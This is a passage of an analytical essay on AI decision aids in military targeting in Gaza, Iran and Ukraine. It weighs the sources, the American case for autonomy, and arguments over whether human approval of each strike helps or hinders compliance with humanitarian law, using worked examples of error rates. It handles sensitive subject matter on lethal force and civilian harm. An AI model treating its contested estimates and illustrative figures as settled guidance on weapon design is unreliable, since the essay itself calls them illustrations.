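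RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. The dispute resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the *Guardian*. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on accounts from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army again denied letting AI select targets. The army also said that witnesses in the film were not fully qualified to testify, Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*.

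Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 report, co-directed the film, which draws partly on earlier investigations. The film therefore does not independently confirm the report, though its twenty-four witnesses are harder to dismiss than the report's six.

If his sources are right, the army could have complied thousands of times with a rule that a human must approve each target, while its strikes broke IHL. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires more than a glance when there is time for more. The officers said that the army usually struck these men at home at night and not during fighting, so there was often time. If the army is right, its own directives already required a real check. The two sides therefore disagree about what analysts did. Records of how long each review took and what the analyst examined could settle that disagreement, but the wording of a rule cannot.

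Faster targeting can also increase civilian deaths without making any single check worse. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical opinion article, notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. He argues that IHL examines attacks one at a time, so it offers little guidance on the total when an army can produce thousands of targets. His objection applies equally to a requirement that a person approve each strike. Limiting how many targets one analyst may approve in a day would slow the pace, but no targeting rule sets such a limit.

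### AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Ukraine

The main American system in the war against Iran, which began in February 2026, is also a decision aid. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to help staff find targets and pass them to commanders. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

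A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and staff had probably prepared many targets before the war, so people could have spent longer than that on each one. Kahn and colleagues give a more informative comparison from before the war, reporting that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each person then handles about 100 times as much work, so either the software has taken over most of the checking or people do less of it.

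Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them might be unable to keep up. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, but nobody in either account measured how many bad recommendations staff caught or missed.

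A deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, during a campaign in which the US military confirmed it was using "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). When the article appeared in March, it was not yet known whether AI had contributed to the strike. Without that information, the strike is evidence of a failure in targeting but not of automation bias.

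Ukraine uses several decision aids, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues establish that such systems are in use but give no error rates or human review times. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His warning cannot show how often human checks in Ukraine fail.

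The reports from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine establish that armies use AI to find targets very quickly, with people formally in charge. They do not show whether fewer civilians would have died with slower checks or none, because nobody can observe the same war under different checks.

### The American case for autonomy

The United States argues that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. In a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, it gave the expert group five kinds of example:

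- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves, so that they do not endanger civilians later.
- Software can make commanders more aware of where civilians are.
- It can help them estimate the effects of an attack.
- Automated identification and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate.
- Robots can take risks in place of soldiers, who then have less need to fire at once in self-defence.

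Only the fourth example clearly involves a weapon that replaces a human choice of target. A requirement that a person approve each strike would still allow self-destructing munitions, better maps of where civilians are, better estimates of harm, and remotely controlled robots that hold fire until an operator is sure. Most of the list is therefore a weak argument against human control, though it is a good argument for military technology. The fourth example shows that a machine can operate within IHL without a human check, as warships' automatic guns already do when they destroy missiles far from civilian traffic.

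Better technology also does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. That does not prove AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may have changed too. Ben Daniel suggests one way both sides could be partly right. If greater precision encourages an army to strike more often, total deaths can rise even as each attack becomes safer. For example, an army that halved civilian deaths per strike but carried out three times as many strikes would kill 50% more civilians.

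### Is human control harmful to compliance?

Hua argues that human control may become unnecessary for complying with IHL, or may even hinder compliance. Armies collect more intelligence than their analysts can absorb, and each step from choosing a target to striking it adds delay. An officer's information may be out of date by the time she approves the strike, whereas a learning system could update its assessment continuously. Hua also relies on Andreas Matthias's point that nobody can meaningfully supervise a machine that has much better information or acts too fast to follow.

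She finds it "far from clear" that the duty of constant care requires any minimum level of human control. She cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which called the duty to do what is feasible "high but not absolute". David Akerson disagrees, arguing that replacing human input with a machine separates the force that owes the duty from its ability to exercise care. His argument is strongest for a weapon that nobody can limit or stop, since a commander who sets narrow limits still exercises care in advance.

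Hua, writing in 2020 about future weapons, acknowledged that machine learning then only helped human operators recognise targets. Her example of what such systems might achieve is AlphaGo Zero, which can learn from each game of Go because the game ends in a clear win or loss. A weapon that learns from its own strikes needs reliable reports of its mistakes, but armies often do not know who was under the rubble after an air strike, and they have often been slow to produce such reports.

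Even so, a control requirement could conflict with the duty of precautions if the machine did better alone. The effect of a human check depends largely on what the person is allowed to do. Suppose the radar-truck munition finds a target and an operator can only veto the strike. If she wrongly approves a share *a* of the false reports, the expected number of wrong strikes near the town is 2 × *a*. At the cadets' rate of about 8 per cent, that number would fall from 2 to 0.16, while an operator who approves everything would leave it at 2. The cadets were judging pictures of aircraft, so their rate is only an illustration. But a veto alone cannot add a wrong strike, whatever the value of *a*.

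An operator who can veto strikes can still make matters worse if she can also order strikes that the software would not have made, or if waiting for her decision delays the defence of civilians. Suppose an automatic gun protecting a town stops nine out of ten incoming rockets, but only six out of ten when its crew must approve each shot. If the enemy fires 20 rockets, two get through without the approval rule and eight get through with it. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each side, to the maximum extent feasible, to protect civilians under its control against the dangers of military operations. A strict approval rule would work against that duty, but a rule that let the crew supervise the gun and switch it off if a civilian aircraft approached would not.

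When an army can choose not to attack, the conflict is less direct. Suppose an unsupervised munition would make 0.1 wrong strikes on average and the only supervised alternative would make 0.5. The duty of precautions favours the unsupervised munition, but a strict control rule forbids it. The commander can obey both rules by not attacking, since IHL never requires an attack. She may also obey both by attacking with the supervised weapon, because a weapon prohibited by treaty is no longer a lawful alternative. But the control rule, which is meant to protect civilians, would then put those near the target in more danger. Crootof's proposal that human control must never weaken IHL would rule out the control rule in this case.

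Before fielding a weapon, an army could test whether its operators catch the software's mistakes and how much time they need to do so. It could show the same scenes to the software alone, to trained operators alone and to operators who can veto the software, then count the wrong strikes, missed targets and seconds lost. The published experiments on aircraft recognition used a similar method, but the advice was wrong half the time by design. The army's test would need realistic error rates and scenes that include civilian vehicles.
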